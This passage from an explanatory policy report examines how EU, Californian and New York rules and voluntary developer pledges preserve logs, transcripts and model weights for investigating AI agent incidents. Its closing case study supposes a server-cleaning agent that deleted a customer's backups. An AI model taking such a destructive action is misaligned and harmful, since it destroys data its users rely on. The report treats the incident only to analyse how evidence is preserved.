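The study supports parts of the proposed order, since the runtime logs disappeared before the transcripts and the full context was never stored. But it covers only one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, examined in a laboratory rather than after an incident. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine working memory or network traffic, or test how long the evidence lasts. They compared their groups with published studies of two other systems. One was AutoGen, a framework for building agents, from which researchers had recovered no record of reasoning or actions.

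### European rules on logs

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which mainly apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Article 12 of the Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not prescribe fields for an agent's tool calls or memory.

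According to RGPD's *Article 19*, an unofficial copy of the provision, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use a system. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for a slow attack. Six months can also be too short for a sudden attack, since Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident described earlier.

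As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer could therefore sell an agent for years without having to log anything under these articles.

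### Reporting an incident without destroying the evidence

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Article 73 gives them 15 days after they become aware of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may file an incomplete report first. It must then investigate without delay, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

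After an incident, a developer will naturally want to fix the system. It can resample a copy of the weights without altering anything, but replacing the deployed model or its prompt may destroy the only complete version of what failed. Article 73 allows such a change once the developer has told the authorities, and does not require it to keep the old version. A better rule would require the developer to save a sealed copy first, which would delay an urgent fix very little.

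Article 73 probably does not require anyone to report yet. Pustozerova and colleagues say it applies from August 2, 2026. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk, so it may be unclear until December 2027 which systems the duty covers. Article 73 also applies to systems on the EU market, so it would not cover a research model that a company only tests internally.

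The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has stronger powers. Since the amendments, it can order a company to give it access to an AI system and to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. These powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with some exceptions, and AI in the largest online platforms. An order could cover logs, weights, checkpoints and training data. But the Office has to know about a problem before it can issue an order, and an order cannot recover what the company has already deleted.

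According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can demand information from a provider and, if that is insufficient, evaluate the model itself, with fines for providers that refuse access. The Act lists interfaces and source code as examples of access. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft of the detailed procedure that also listed the weights, internal access and the machines that host the model.

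### The code of practice and two American laws

The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on Article 73 that a separate duty covers serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Providers report these incidents to the AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the code that asks for a root cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A developer that had deleted its logs could satisfy that wording with a very short account. Signatories to the final code agree to keep the documentation they gather about an incident for at least five years. This documentation would probably include a transcript collected for the report, but not the model's weights.

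California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law also covers unreleased models. If they black out parts of a published document, they must keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but generally allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws mainly cover safety plans and reports, and neither requires developers to keep the artifacts an investigator would examine for a set period.

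| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Logs | Weights and checkpoints | Training data | State of files and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | At least six months | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Applies, but its scope is unclear | No retention period | Limits changes to the system; no duty to archive | No | No |
| AI Office preservation orders | Available for some systems | If ordered | If ordered | If ordered | If ordered and the company has it |
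| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Probably, if gathered for an incident report | No | No | Probably, if gathered for an incident report |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | No | No | No |

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them. An investigator can learn from this documentation which methods and kinds of data a developer used, but nobody can retrain a model from a description of its data.

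### Promises to keep the weights

Developers do some of the most useful preservation voluntarily. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models deployed for significant internal use, which matters because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never released. Anthropic decides which internal use is significant, and a model that staff only tested might not qualify.

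If a company keeps only one thing, the weights are a good choice, because an investigator needs them to resample and cannot recreate them from a training recipe. But the promise does not cover intermediate checkpoints, optimizer state, training data or the serving software. Without that software, an investigator could not find a fault like the Claude server bugs of 2025 from the weights. The promise also lasts only as long as the company. If the company closes, creditors or a buyer would decide what happens to the archive.

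### Why developers update, delete and withhold

Developers often have good reasons for practices that make investigations harder, such as changing a model or its software behind an unchanged interface. This lets a provider fix a security hole for every customer in one evening, without waiting for each of them to install anything. But outside investigators may then spend weeks testing a different model from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each observed behavior to the version, settings and document store that produced it. There is no established way to do this yet. As a simple start, the provider could send customers a hash of the current weights and configuration with each response. Customers could then detect an unannounced change without seeing the weights. Proving that the named version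 wrote the response would still require a replay.

Users give chatbots medical details and business secrets, and deleting the transcripts prevents strangers from later reading or stealing them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, but could keep those that violated its usage policies for up to two years. They recommend a similar arrangement, in which a developer extends the initial period if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest keeping logs longer where agents make purchases or help with financial decisions. This is a sensible compromise, though it only works if someone notices the harm before the initial period ends. A developer could also keep a hash of each deleted transcript to check whether a copy that a customer later produces has been altered.

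Some customers want the developer to store nothing, and a hospital or law firm may be unable to use an outside model on any other terms. OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero-retention contracts to approved customers, with exceptions where the law requires storage. If an agent used under such a contract causes harm, the developer has no transcript to examine and may not be able to find out whether other customers had the same problem. The customer can still keep its own record, and a contract could require this for agents that can delete files or spend money. Ezell and colleagues instead suggest strict conditions for who may have a zero-retention contract, which would mainly reduce deliberate misuse.

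Trade secrecy is the hardest of these interests for outsiders to weigh. Training data and methods are very valuable to competitors, and details of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a system to force its owner to disclose confidential information in the incident report, and that companies afraid of exposure may report less. But the developer has a stake in how an investigation turns out, and secrecy lets it decide which explanations anyone else can test.

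A developer can keep complete records even if it discloses only some of them. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a developer logs from the part it discloses, and suggest different levels of detail for the public, researchers and courts. Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators work on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface. There is a precedent in aviation, where European law requires people in the industry to report safety occurrences but protects those who report and requires the removal of identifying details.

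### The backup incident after seven months

Suppose the server agent deleted the customer's backups in early May 2026, the developer normally deletes transcripts after 30 days, and an investigator arrives in early December. The customer discovered the loss on the ninth day, which left three weeks to ask the developer to keep the transcripts.

| Record | Nobody asks for it until December | The developer preserves everything it has on day nine |
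|---|---|---|
| Values in GPU memory | Gone within moments | Gone |
| Sampling seed and batch sizes | Never recorded | Never recorded |
| Developer's copy of the transcript | Gone since June | Kept |
| Customer's copy of the session | Exists if the agent stores sessions locally, as OpenClaw does | The same, unless the customer deletes it |
| Customer's disk | Seven months of later changes | A copy made that day might still contain parts of the deleted folder |
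| Backup service's record of the timeout | Depends on that service's policy | Kept if the customer asks the service in time |
| Deployed weights | Kept only if the developer chooses to | Kept |
| Serving software and settings | Probably replaced by updates | Kept if the developer saves that version |
| Two checkpoints, training code and fine-tuning data | Kept only if the developer chooses to | Kept |
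| Attempts from reinforcement learning | Discarded before the incident | Discarded |

The company in the example kept the transcript, the weights and most of the training material, but none of the rules in the previous table would have required it to without an order. The AI Office could have issued one if the company sold the agent in Europe and built it on its own general-purpose model. The Office would have needed a reason connected with compliance, and could not have issued the order just to help a customer find out why its backups were gone. California's law would not have helped either, since the loss of one company's files is far from a critical safety incident.

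The European log rules might not help even after they take effect. An agent that cleans up an ordinary company's servers is probably not high-risk, and even if it were, the six-month minimum for keeping logs would have expired in November. Under ordinary US litigation law, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, so a written complaint from the customer on day nine could have done more to save the transcript than any of the AI laws.
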